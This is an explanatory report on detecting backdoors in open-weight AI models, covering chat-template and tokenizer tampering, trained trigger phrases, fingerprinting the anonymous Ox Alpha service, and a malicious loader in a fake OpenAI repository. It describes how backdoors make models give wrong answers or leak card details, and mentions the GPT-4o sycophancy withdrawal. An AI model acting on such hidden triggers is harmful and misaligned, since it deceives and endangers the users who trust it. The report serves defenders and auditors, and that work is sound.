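# Detecting and evaluating backdoors in anonymously published open-weight AI models

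## Open weights, backdoors and the separate questions to ask of an unknown model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not its maker also publishes the training data and code. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately places in a model so that it appears only when a particular signal is present. Public repositories can host open-weight models that contain backdoors. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted about 2.1 million models on Hugging Face, the largest of these repositories, in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. Anyone with an account can add a model, and the files do not show who trained it or who changed it afterwards.

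People who use an anonymously published open-weight model may worry that it will leak their data, that it is not the model its label names, or that some rare phrase will make it do harm. Each worry calls for different evidence. Telling them apart requires knowing something about what a published model consists of, since only some of its parts can act by themselves.

### The parts of a published model

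A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights. To run a checkpoint, a program converts the input text into numbers and multiplies these through layers of weights to calculate a score for every possible next fragment of text. The program picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This arithmetic doesn't open files or network connections, so weights alone cannot send anyone's data anywhere. But they do determine the output text, which may be a wrong answer, insecure code, or a command that another program executes.

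A tokenizer matches each fragment of text, called a token, to a number. Its table typically has tens of thousands of entries and is stored in a plain text file, which NVIDIA notes is much easier to modify than the weights. In NVIDIA's example, the model outputs the number that stood for "deny" during training, but an edited tokenizer converts it to "allow". In *Tokenizer Tampering*, written for the security firm HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) showed that editing one entry can alter the commands that software executes on a model's behalf, without changing the weights.

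The chat template is a short program that turns a conversation into the single sequence of tokens the model expects. It marks which words come from the user, which from earlier answers, and which from the system prompt, which holds the deployer's standing instructions. It runs at every request, before the model processes anything. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to the templates of existing models. The extra lines searched the user's message for a certain phrase and, if they found it, inserted an instruction that the user never saw. The weights were identical to the originals, but the package as a whole now had a backdoor. Weights, tokenizer and template are often distributed together in a single GGUF file, a common format for compressed copies of models. Hugging Face held over 1.8 million GGUF files in April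 2026.

Some models also come with loader code. A new design may need operations that the standard software lacks, so the maker ships Python files with the weights. The user's computer runs these files while loading the model if the user has turned on a setting that allows it. Like any other program the user starts, they can read documents, copy passwords and contact a server, even before the model produces any output. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, 1.74% of the total. Even a weight file can contain instructions if it uses pickle, an older format for storing Python data. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that opening a pickle file can run code and that the site's scanner is not foolproof. It suggests the safetensors format as one alternative.

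An agent program connects a model to tools. When the model's output contains a request to run a command or open a web page, the program carries it out, so harmful text can lead to harmful action. Fogel and colleagues had a web-browsing agent buy goods from a mock shop. When the payment form appeared, the altered template inserted its instruction, the model wrote a request to send the card details to a test server, and the agent program executed it. This happened in all four trials that reached the payment form and in none of the three that did not. The purchases went through normally. The trials show how each step of the attack works, but seven are too few to estimate how often it would succeed elsewhere.

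Users' data can also be exposed when a model has no backdoor. If the model runs on somebody else's servers, the operator of those servers, who may not be the model's maker, receives every prompt and can store it or pass it on.

### Backdoors and the faults that resemble them

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small language models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put a short phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to the user's suggestion. The trained model answers "Lima" when a user suggests Quito, but answers "Quito" if the message starts with "Quartz ledger:". The phrase is the trigger, and the wrong answer it causes is the payload.

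A trigger can also be a date, a topic or a situation, such as the appearance of a payment form. Researchers call a backdoored language model a sleeper agent if it behaves normally in testing and harmfully once triggered. Experiments in 2024 made the term familiar. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a backdoor attack as one that makes a model perform an "adversary-selected behaviour" in response to a pattern in its input, which means that somebody chose the behaviour.

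Several ordinary faults can look the same from outside.

- **A bug** is a mistake in code or packaging. Siddiq and colleagues ran an automatic checker over the loader code on Hugging Face, and it raised at least one warning in 7.70% of the repositories that had such code. About four in five warnings concerned careless handling of errors. Contributors who know little about security can publish unsafe code with no ill intent.
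- **A bias** is a lean that the model picked up from its training data. It can depend on the topic, so that the mere mention of a subject seems to switch it on.
- **A jailbreak** is an input with which a user gets round a model's restrictions. It may be an odd string of words that changes the model's behaviour at a stroke, much as a trigger does, but the user discovered the weakness and nobody had to plant it.
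- **Memorised text** appears when a prompt matches the opening of a passage in the training data and the model continues with the rest, which may include a person's name or a web address.
- **A habit left over from training** is a tendency that the training process rewarded without anyone's intending the result. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, recall that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of its model GPT-4o after outside evaluation found excessive sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and encouragement of self-harm.

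The GPT-4o update and Khilar's triggered model both agreed with users when they should have corrected them. Khilar's model has a backdoor because its maker put it there and published the fact. A trigger helps an investigator a little, because it is hard to see how ordinary training would make a model's honesty depend on the words "Quartz ledger:", whereas a dependence on a political or technical topic could easily arise by accident. Even so, NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the training data unless the investigator makes further assumptions about the attack.

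A model's behaviour alone does not show that someone planted a backdoor in it. Intent matters a great deal to anyone who wants to accuse the maker, but it may hardly matter to someone deciding whether to install the model, because an accidental flaw can do the same damage.

### Attack success rate and false trigger rate

Two figures describe how well a known backdoor works. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines the attack success rate as the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload still appears.

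Suppose an auditor sends a model 200 prompts that contain the trigger and 5,000 that do not. The payload appears in 190 answers to the triggered prompts and in 10 answers to the others. The attack success rate is 190/200, or 95%, and the false trigger rate is 10/5,000, or 0.2%. The effect of that false trigger rate depends on how rare the trigger is. If one request in 10,000 contains it, a million requests will include 100 triggered ones, which will produce about 95 payloads. The other 999,900 will produce about 2,000. Roughly 95% of the payloads would then appear in answers to requests without the trigger, and an alert user might notice them.

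An attacker therefore has a reason to choose triggers that rarely misfire. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes tests of backdoored tool-using models on 1,000 triggered and 5,000 ordinary queries per configuration. Attack success exceeded 94% in every configuration. One-word triggers misfired on 0.8% to 1.2% of ordinary queries, and two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%. The paper's term for this misfire rate is "false positive rate", which in other work means the rate at which a detector reports clean models as backdoored.

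Either rate needs a comparison, because a trigger phrase may also change a clean model's answers. Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models with the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger, on 500 factual questions per condition. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no trigger. The trigger alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average, but the two together reduced it to 14.8%. That is strong evidence of a backdoor, but the experimenters knew the trigger and had a clean copy for comparison, and an outsider with an unknown model may have neither. Most of Khilar's experiments used a model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, so a blind search through all four-token phrases would cover nearly six billion billion candidates.

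### Six questions about an unknown model

Arguments about a suspicious model often run six questions together:

1. Who made the model?
2. What is its lineage, that is, which earlier models, vocabularies or weights does it descend from?
3. Who operates it?
4. Is this copy unaltered?
5. What does the model do?
6. Did someone mean it to do that?

Verifying a file's origin leaves other questions about the model open. Suppose an engineer at a well-known company signs an upload, and the downloaded file has the same hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) as the uploaded one. The matching hash shows that nobody altered the copy on the way. As Hugging Face explains, the signature guarantees the file's origin but not its safety. The engineer may still have started from another company's checkpoint without saying so. The model may contain a backdoor that the engineer placed there,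 or one that came unnoticed from the base model, the earlier checkpoint the engineer worked from. A customer who uses the model through a website also has to find out who runs the servers and whether they run this file.

It is just as common for a model to differ openly from its original. Harabor, Ye and colleagues report in *Ghost Hunt* that over 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has edited the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Comparing hashes would flag all of these models as different from their originals, but would not show whether anyone had also added a backdoor.

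The documents that accompany a model seldom fill these gaps. Provenance is the documented history of a checkpoint from its training to the copy in hand. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organisation, and found no mention of provenance methods, though they caution that developers may have used methods they did not report. Documentation is lacking partly because many people, often in several countries, modify and republish open models, and each may record only the latest step or nothing. The original developers usually release full-size weights and leave the compressed versions to volunteers. Fogel and colleagues point out that no mechanism verifies that the template in a repackaged file matches the original.

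### Downloaded files and hosted access

Someone who publishes model files anonymously reveals nearly everything except their name. A tester can compute hashes, read the template and loader code line by line, and run the model on an isolated computer while recording any attempt to reach the network. The tester can also repeat an experiment on the same checkpoint. If the base model is available too, subtracting its weights from the suspect model's shows what changed, and Khilar used such differences to pick out a word of the trigger without running the suspect model. The files also remain available. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because the model ran on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model for which Casper and colleagues report over 3 million downloads a month.

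A stealth model is one offered to the public without its maker's name, as Ox Alpha was. If it is available only through a hosted service, outsiders can compare its answers, its response times and the way the service counts tokens with those of known models, but they cannot hash the weights or read the template. A strange answer may come from the weights, a hidden system prompt or a filter the operator has added, and the operator can swap the model between tests. Every test prompt also goes to an unidentified company or person. Once the operator switches the service off, outsiders can no longer rerun a test to check an earlier result.

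## Ox Alpha, an anonymous model identified from the outside

The stealth model Ox Alpha was free for anyone to use for about a week in August 2026, before its maker identified itself. Outsiders could test only the hosted service, but they identified the model's family and found good evidence of who was running it. The maker later confirmed the model's identity, so the case also shows which of the outsiders' clues were reliable.

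### Six days without a name

OpenRouter is a marketplace that forwards users' requests to models on many companies' servers. On 20 August it listed Ox Alpha, a free model that it described as suited to coding and long agent tasks (*Ox Alpha*, 2026). The model accepted text, images and video, up to 1,048,576 tokens at a time. OpenRouter said that a third party had developed the model and was operating it, but had chosen to remain anonymous. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, offered Ox Alpha on the same day and advertised a capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day, so the provider was probably a large company.

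People disagreed about who made Ox Alpha. On 22 August Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, reported that most guesses favoured Z.ai, the Beijing company, formerly Zhipu AI, that makes the GLM models. A rival analysis of the tokenizer favoured Microsoft's MAI family. A day later Riley (2026), in *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha*, added the electronics company Xiaomi, whose MiMo team had previewed unbranded models before. *Ox Alpha is GLM*, an analysis on the site dejan.ai, reports that many people first suspected Google's Gemini because several Google employees had begun posting vague hints.

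Z.ai had already tested GLM-5 anonymously on OpenRouter in February 2026, under the name Pony Alpha. But the word "Alpha" didn't show who made Ox Alpha, because other companies had used it too. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* identifies Quasar Alpha as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Sherlock Alpha as xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

On 26 August Z.ai told Bloomberg that Ox Alpha was its new model GLM-5.3-Flash. According to News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026), OpenRouter listed the model under its real name five hours later. Z.ai published the weights on Hugging Face the same day under the MIT licence. Until then outsiders had no authentic copy to download, though imitation sites and fake weights used the Ox Alpha name.

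### Counting tokens from outside

The best evidence of lineage came from the tokenizer. A hosted service usually reports how many tokens each prompt contained, because customers pay by the token. Tokenizers divide text differently, so the count depends on which one the service uses. Many makers publish their tokenizers, and a tester can run these locally and compare their counts with the service's.

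A blogger, davedean (2026), in *Identifying Pony Alpha*, explained the method two days after Pony Alpha appeared. It has four steps:

1. Send a short fixed prompt, such as "Hello", and note the reported count. It might be 2,014, because the service adds a hidden system prompt and formatting.
2. Send the same prompt with a probe string added, such as "Hello elephant". The count might now be 2,018.
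3. Subtract. The hidden text adds the same amount to both counts and cancels out, so the probe takes up four tokens.
4. Run the probe through the public tokenizers and see which of them also divide it into four.

The subtraction fails if the hidden text changes between requests, for instance because it includes the time. It also fails if the end of the prompt and the start of the probe merge into a single token. A careful tester repeats the baseline measurement and puts a separator before the probe.

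One string proves little, since many vocabularies will give the same token count for it. davedean used 17 strings to compare Pony Alpha with four tokenizers. All four matched Pony Alpha's count on six of the strings, including "Hello, world!" and "The quick brown fox", so those six could not separate the candidates. A fifteen-digit number was far more useful, taking nine tokens in Pony Alpha and GLM-4, fifteen in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and five in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. A pair of control markers that GLM models use to open a text took two tokens in Pony Alpha and GLM-4, and between six and eight in the other vocabularies. Across the eleven strings that did separate the candidates, GLM-4 matched Pony Alpha on ten, Qwen 2.5 on five, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 on four each.

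The only mismatch was a string of three emoji, which took seven tokens in Pony Alpha and nine in GLM-4. davedean suspected a small tokenizer update and correctly concluded that Pony Alpha was probably the forthcoming GLM-5.

In August other testers applied the method to Ox Alpha. A developer known as unclecode built modelprint, a tool that sends an anonymous service nine probes, four of which count tokens. Jonathan Turner collected other people's measurements in a post on 25 August, and the browser company Tabbit summarised the post in *Jonathan Turner* (2026). Joseph Elstner ran a larger comparison, with 95 probes and 14 candidate vocabularies. Each score in the table is the number of strings for which a vocabulary gave the same token count as the anonymous model.

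| Model tested | Test | Strings | Best GLM score | Best score outside GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | davedean | 17 | 16 (GLM-4) | 11 (Qwen 2.5) |
| Ox Alpha | modelprint, reported by Riley | 4 | 4 (GLM-5.3) | 2 at most |
| Ox Alpha | Turner's collection, summarised by Tabbit | 50 | 50 (GLM-5.3) | 18 (MiMo) |
| Ox Alpha | Elstner | 95 | 95 (GLM-5) | 46 |

Elstner also tried the older GLM vocabulary, which matched on 84 of the 95 probes. The test could therefore distinguish two generations of one company's tokenizer, and the gap fits davedean's guess that the vocabulary changed with GLM-5. The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, in *Тепер ми знаємо, хто стояв за вірусною ШІ-моделлю Ox Alpha*, likewise reported a match with the GLM-5 family on all 95.

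Coincidence can't explain a score like that. If an unrelated vocabulary had a 46 in 95 chance of matching each probe, and the probes were independent, it would match all 95 about once in 10<sup>30</sup> attempts. The true odds are less extreme because the probes are not independent. A vocabulary that splits one long number in a certain way will split others similarly. A more serious alternative is that another company adopted Z.ai's vocabulary, which is published along with its open weights, or built Ox Alpha on a GLM checkpoint. Token counts also wouldn't distinguish Z.ai's own models from one another, even where their sizes and architectures differ. For example, Raschka notes in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* that GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, compared with 744 billion for GLM-5.2, and uses a different arrangement of attention layers, the parts of the network that relate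 each token to earlier ones.

Some analysts read the same tokenizer as evidence for an American company. Riley mentions one who thought the token counts matched cl100k_base, an encoding that OpenAI created. Most likely, these analysts chose test strings that could not tell the candidate tokenizers apart. In davedean's measurements, GLM-4, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 gave identical counts for all six strings of ordinary English, web address or program code. Anyone who tested Ox Alpha mainly on such strings could have found a good match with several vocabularies. Long numbers, Chinese text, emoji and control markers distinguish the vocabularies much better.

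The service reported 296, 296, 884 and 1,064 tokens for four video clips, the same as GLM-5V-Turbo, Z.ai's public vision model. Four clips are few, and Turner had not repeated any of the measurements, but the comparison helped to explain why no public model matched Ox Alpha completely. Ox Alpha accepted both video and a million tokens, while GLM-5.3 accepted a million tokens but only text, and GLM-5V-Turbo accepted video but only 200,000 tokens. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concluded that the model might be an upgraded variant that Z.ai had not released. This evidence did not give outsiders the product's name, and one user who commented after the release had taken the model for GLM 5.5.

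### Error messages and the operator

Token counts could not show whose servers were running the model, so testers sent deliberately malformed requests. Web software checks each request before it reaches the model, and if a field is missing or has an impossible value, it returns an error message without running the model. Programmers at each company word these messages in their own way.

Ox Alpha's service answered malformed requests with a Java class path and the error code 1214. A class path is the internal name of a component in a Java program, and it can reveal how a company organises its software. In Turner's account, as Tabbit summarises it, the errors were identical byte for byte to those from the public GLM-5.3 service. In a control test, GLM weights running on another host produced errors in a different format, so the messages came from the serving software rather than the weights.

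A model's vocabulary travels with its weights, because the model has learned what each token number stands for. Anyone who runs it elsewhere has to keep the numbering or retrain the model. If an American start-up had downloaded GLM weights and served them as Ox Alpha, the token counts would have matched GLM's, but the errors would probably have differed from Z.ai's. A Xiaomi model hosted on Z.ai's usual servers would have produced Z.ai's errors with different token counts. Since both the counts and the errors matched, the simplest explanation was a GLM model running on Z.ai's own system.

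Riley quotes unclecode's warning in modelprint's documentation that "Matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity". One company can serve different models with the same software, and different companies can run the same software. The second possibility is relevant to Z.ai, which earned 74% of its 2025 revenue from installations on customers' own premises, according to News Anyway. If those customers receive Z.ai's serving software along with the models, their servers may return the same errors as Z.ai's own.

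An intermediary can also rewrite errors before they reach the user. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) recounts how OpenRouter did this for an earlier stealth model from OpenAI. The team had about 24 hours to disguise the provider-specific error formats and message identifiers. Some users still recognised the source from the token counts and tool-call format. The absence of a telltale error is therefore no evidence against a suspected operator. Someone could also fake an error, though nobody had an obvious reason to imitate Z.ai's.

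### Hunter Alpha and the weaker clues

Asking a model who made it is not a reliable way to identify it. Ox Alpha persistently named an unknown organisation as its maker, according to 24 Канал, but a model's answer reflects only what its training or system prompt makes likely, and the operator controls the system prompt. Even without a system prompt, the answer can mislead, since a company may train a model on text generated by another company's model, including sentences that give that model's name.

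Style is somewhat better, but it has the same weakness. *Ox Alpha is GLM* compared texts by how well they compress together. If C(x) is the length of text x after compression and C(xy) the length of the two texts joined and compressed, the distance between them is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Two answers that each compress to 10 kilobytes might compress to 14 kilobytes together if they share many phrases, which gives a distance of 0.4, or to 19 if they share few, which gives a distance of 0.9. The analysis found Ox Alpha close to GLM and was right about the maker. But a model trained on GLM's answers might also be close to GLM, and the topic or length of the answers can shift the measure. Tabbit's *12-Prompt Stylometry Fingerprint Study* describes another comparison, based on only twelve prompts, that found Ox Alpha similar to GLM-5.3.

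A model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, is even weaker evidence of its origin. A tester can estimate the cutoff by asking about events month by month, but many companies train on much the same public text, and several may stop collecting it at about the same time. Asking the model for the date directly only produces another self-report.

Hunter Alpha, a stealth model from earlier in 2026, shows how such clues can mislead. It was widely thought to be a new model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, until Xiaomi claimed it. In August, *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* still treated Hunter Alpha as the debut of DeepSeek's V4 and gave this as a reason to consider DeepSeek for Ox Alpha as well, though it noted that DeepSeek's tokenizer failed to match. Unlike the token counts, this precedent depended on who was thought to have made Hunter Alpha, and even the correct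 answer would have pointed to Xiaomi, which did not make Ox Alpha either.

Early test scores didn't help identify who built Ox Alpha either. Ben Davis, a developer, gave it ten tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and it scored above 80%, compared with 65% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Davis warned that ten tasks were too few. Riley reports that on the full set, Ox Alpha roughly matched a medium setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The first result was too noisy to support the conclusion that only a leading American company could have built the model.

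### Two promises about the prompts

People sent Ox Alpha about 23 trillion tokens through OpenRouter in six days, by News Anyway's count. Much of this was presumably source code, given how OpenRouter and OpenCode promoted the model. OpenRouter stated in its listing that the provider retained prompts and answers but did not use them for training. For other uses, it referred readers to its terms for stealth models. Riley noticed that the site's broader terms for anonymous previews in general allowed the data to be used for training, evaluation and improvement.

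A later version of the terms partly reconciles these statements. Under OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), dated 14 September, some stealth providers may collect users' content for training, and each listing will indicate whether the provider intends to do so. If the August terms worked the same way, the promise not to train applied to Ox Alpha. The promise still did not specify how long the provider would keep users' prompts or which of its employees could read them.

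According to Tabbit, OpenCode's announcement instead promised zero data retention from a provider it did not name. OpenRouter defines zero retention on its own service as no routine storage after processing, and distinguishes it from arrangements in which a provider keeps prompts to prevent abuse. OpenCode may have meant something slightly different. The two promises did not necessarily conflict, because they covered different routes to the model and the provider could have handled each route's traffic separately, but users could not find out whether it did.

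A careful user could have logged everything their coding agent sent from their computer, which might include whole files they had never pasted into a prompt. They could also have confirmed that the requests went to OpenRouter or OpenCode, and saved a dated copy of the terms. Once the intermediary passed a request to the provider, the user could not tell from the answers whether a server had kept it. They could have planted a unique false fact in a prompt and watched for it in the provider's later models. If it turned up, that would be evidence of training, but its absence would prove very little about training and nothing about storage.

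For everything else, users had to trust a provider they could not identify. OpenRouter presumably knew who the provider was, since the two had to arrange the preview, but it could not inspect the provider's servers. After the announcement, OpenRouter kept the statement about retention and changed the listing to name Z.ai as developer and operator, so users at least knew which company to hold to that statement.

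Some of them also had legal reasons to care about the name. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department had added Zhipu AI to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. An American firm might have wanted legal advice before sending code to Z.ai, but during the preview it could infer the company's involvement only from the fingerprints. The location of the servers is less clear. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* reports the company's statement that Chinese-made chips handled all requests during the test, but those chips may have been outside China.

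### From the served model to the published weights

Z.ai's announcement is strong evidence that it made Ox Alpha. The company knew whether the model was its own, OpenRouter changed its listing to agree, and the real maker would likely have denied a false claim. The announcement is weaker evidence that the weights on Hugging Face are the ones that answered requests during the preview, because Z.ai could use the product name "GLM-5.3-Flash" for more than one checkpoint. NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved* reports that Z.ai ran the preview partly to collect feedback, and the company might have adjusted the model in response. Six days leave little time for large changes, so the two are probably the same or nearly so. On the Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a user asked whether this was Ox Alpha, and several others answered yes without reporting any test.

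The difference matters mainly to people who want to use the published files to investigate what the preview did. If an agent running on Ox Alpha had sent a suspicious command on 22 August, a clean result from testing the weights released on 26 August would clear the served model only if it had used the same weights.

Customers of hosted models often face the same problem. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) notes that people who use a model through resellers cannot confirm that it is the one advertised, and cites audits in which a substantial share of commercial services deviated from the vendor's reference weights. It proposes a fingerprint based on the distribution of a model's single-token answers. Suppose a tester had asked Ox Alpha for a number 200 times and received 7 in 60% of the answers, 4 in 25% and 3 in 15%, and that the published weights, with the same prompt and settings,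 gave 58%, 27% and 15%. Half the sum of the absolute differences is 2 percentage points, well within the variation expected from 200 answers. A model that gave 30%, 20% and 50% would differ by 35 points, far more than chance would explain. Combining many such prompts would make a demanding test, but only if someone had collected Ox Alpha's answers while the preview was running.

Users who saved ordinary conversations can make a different comparison even now. They feed a saved prompt and answer into the published model and read off the probability it assigns to each token that Ox Alpha actually produced. The average logarithm of these probabilities,

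L = (1/n) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | everything before it),

measures how well the published weights predict the saved text. Suppose L is −0.50 for 2,000 saved tokens under GLM-5.3-Flash and −0.65 under GLM-5.3. The difference of 0.15 per token adds up to 300, so the text is e<sup>300</sup> times more probable under GLM-5.3-Flash. That would rule out GLM-5.3, but it would not show that the published checkpoint was the source, because a slightly different version might predict the text even better. As a check, the tester has the published model write fresh answers to the same prompts and calculates L for those. If the saved answers score clearly worse than the model's own, something differs between the preview and the release.

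A difference in output between Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3-Flash may not come from the weights. The tester has to reproduce the hidden system prompt, which *Ox Alpha is GLM* reports extracting, as well as the sampling settings and the chat template. Z.ai replaced the template on the day of release and, in a notice on the page for *GLM-5.3-Flash*, asked people who had downloaded the model before 0:30 on 27 August, Beijing time, to fetch the template again. A user on the same page complained that Z.ai's online service was putting many stray line breaks into the model's reasoning, which had not happened with Ox Alpha, and suspected a bug in the platform. Numerical precision can also affect the output. In *GLM 5.3 Flash GGUF*, vcruz305 names a separate official repository of weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format, but a service may run a more compressed version to save memory. Rounding also varies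 between types of chip. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then differ. Word-for-word agreement over long answers would therefore be strong evidence that the models match, but a divergence after fifty words would be only weak evidence that they don't.

Comparisons that reveal which family a model belongs to can be poor at telling close relatives apart. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes an experiment with odd tokens that made GPT-3 models behave strangely. The strange behaviour persisted when OpenAI trained the models further to follow instructions, so its pattern showed which base model each had come from. Because the behaviour persists through further training, the same test would not easily separate a preview of GLM-5.3-Flash from a release that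 Z.ai had trained a little longer. A tester needs prompts to which close relatives respond differently. Comparing weights is the more direct way to study descent, but it is impossible when one of the two models was only ever available as a service.

Saved conversations also cover only what users asked. A preview checkpoint with a backdoor could match the published weights on every ordinary prompt and differ only on a trigger that nobody had typed. Z.ai could have reduced this uncertainty by publishing a hash of the weights on 20 August, when the preview began. Anyone could then have checked whether the files released six days later matched it, though users would still have had to trust that Z.ai's servers were running those weights during the preview.

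## Files published under a borrowed name

While Ox Alpha's maker was still anonymous, a publisher calling itself Era Logic LLC offered files on Hugging Face that it presented as the model. It described itself as a Silicon Valley technology company with a website "coming soon", and Ox Alpha as an internal experiment that had surfaced before any announcement. Z.ai's statement of 26 August contradicted this account, but a careful reader could have doubted the files before then because of Era Logic's own figures.

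### 800 billion weights in 100 GB

Era Logic listed about 800 billion parameters, each with one of three values: −1, 0 or +1. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information, and Era Logic gave the same figure as the model's effective precision. The weights would therefore need

800 billion × 1.58 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 158 billion bytes, or 158 GB.

Era Logic listed 20 files of 5 GB each, 100 GB in all, which is exactly one bit per weight. One bit can distinguish two values but not three. Compression could fit three-valued weights into that space if about 77% of them were zero, but the effective precision would then be 1 bit instead of 1.58.

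Era Logic hedged by calling the parameters "logical", a word it did not define. It may have meant that the model uses some stored weights in several places and that the total counts each use. At 1.58 bits each, about 506 billion weights fit in 100 GB, so more than a third of the 800 billion would have to be repeats. That is possible, but it doesn't fit the real model either, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, which has 320 billion parameters. Its weights would take up about 320 GB at the 8 bits Z.ai used to serve the preview, or 63 GB if they were three-valued.

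This kind of arithmetic check exposes only careless impostors, since anyone can choose figures that agree. Era Logic's other evidence was a test in which Ox Alpha fully solved 18 of 72 valid tasks from Terminal-Bench 3.0, a benchmark of command-line work. But the tester had used the hosted service, so a downloader could learn nothing about the files from the score.

A downloader could have checked for a connection between the files and the service by running the files' tokenizer on the probe strings outsiders were already sending to the service, then comparing token counts. Different counts would have been strong evidence against a connection, but matching counts would have meant little because Z.ai's vocabulary is public.

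The inconsistencies do not show that the files were malicious. The files could have contained another model, or numbers that produced nothing useful. Hugging Face counted 179 downloads of them in a month.

On 22 August, another Hugging Face user responded to the same demand by creating a placeholder repository for compressed copies of Ox Alpha and openly stating that it held no weights. The user told people not to download supposed Ox Alpha files unless they could verify the files' provenance and licence, and explained that nobody can legitimately convert a hosted model into a downloadable file without access to an authorised checkpoint.

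### Eighty new domains

Other people borrowed the name for websites. The security company Netcraft counted 80 new domains containing "oxalpha" or "ox-alpha" between 20 and 26 August (*Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged*, 2026). Ox Alpha had no official chat page, so a site that offered chat could easily look like the maker's own. On 26 August one of these sites was Google's first result for the model's name. At least one site invited visitors to paste in an entire codebase.

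Some of the sites did give access to the real model, by passing each visitor's prompt to the free service and returning the answer. They stopped working when OpenRouter closed the anonymous listing. The sites' owners could read every prompt and answer. OpenRouter's statement about how the provider would treat prompts did not bind these owners, so visitors had one more unknown party to trust. Netcraft's count does not show how many owners kept or misused what they received, and some of the 80 domains may never have hosted a working site.

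A company can normally ask a host or registrar to take down a site that misuses its name. Netcraft points out that Ox Alpha had no known rights holder, and that its maker could not have requested a takedown without revealing itself. Outsiders could not prove a site was fake either, because they had no official identity to compare it with.

### A false OpenAI release

Impostors also use the names of companies that publish openly. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. On 7 May the security firm HiddenLayer found malicious code in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The real repository was openai/privacy-filter. The fake one copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository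 and run a start file or a Python script named loader.py, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

The script first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader. It then called a function whose name suggested it checked the files' integrity. The function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command led to a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, it failed silently.

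The theft did not involve the weights and needed no prompt, trigger or output from the model, so no detector that looks for behaviour trained into a model would have caught it. The setting that normally stops loader code from running automatically would not have helped either, because the instructions told users to start the script themselves. Because the command was on another site, the attacker could change what it did without changing any file in the repository.

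The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two apparently machine-generated patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The download count is therefore a poor estimate of how many people the attack harmed, and the repository's popularity was not a good reason to trust its files.

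The investigators also found other repositories through the likes. Some of the suspicious accounts followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April under names that included Qwen, DeepSeek and other well-known models. The loader in all six had a different hash from the one in the false OpenAI repository, but it worked in nearly the same way and fetched its command from the same address.

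The shared address is the strongest part of this evidence. A seller of fake accounts could have supplied the same followers to unrelated customers, and one criminal can copy another's script. But someone who copied the script and left the address unchanged would have handed control of the victims' computers to the original attacker, so a single group probably ran all seven repositories. HiddenLayer is more cautious about a link to an earlier campaign on npm, a repository of JavaScript packages, and calls the two campaigns "possibly linked". A domain that supplied the password-stealing program had also supplied a different malicious file, which contacted a server known from the npm attacks.

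### Checking files before running them

Someone who wants to avoid files like these can make six checks, most of them without running the model:

1. Reach the repository through a link on the maker's own website. Hugging Face verifies some organisations, but the security firm Protect AI warns that users easily overlook a missing badge, and that a program downloading a model gets no sign of whether the organisation is verified.
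2. Pin the revision. Hugging Face gives each saved change to a repository its own identifier, called a commit hash, and a download request can specify one. A request without it normally fetches whatever is newest.
3. Look at the file formats. Safetensors files hold numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Pickle is not the only format that can run code: Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that some files for Keras, a machine-learning library, can do so too.
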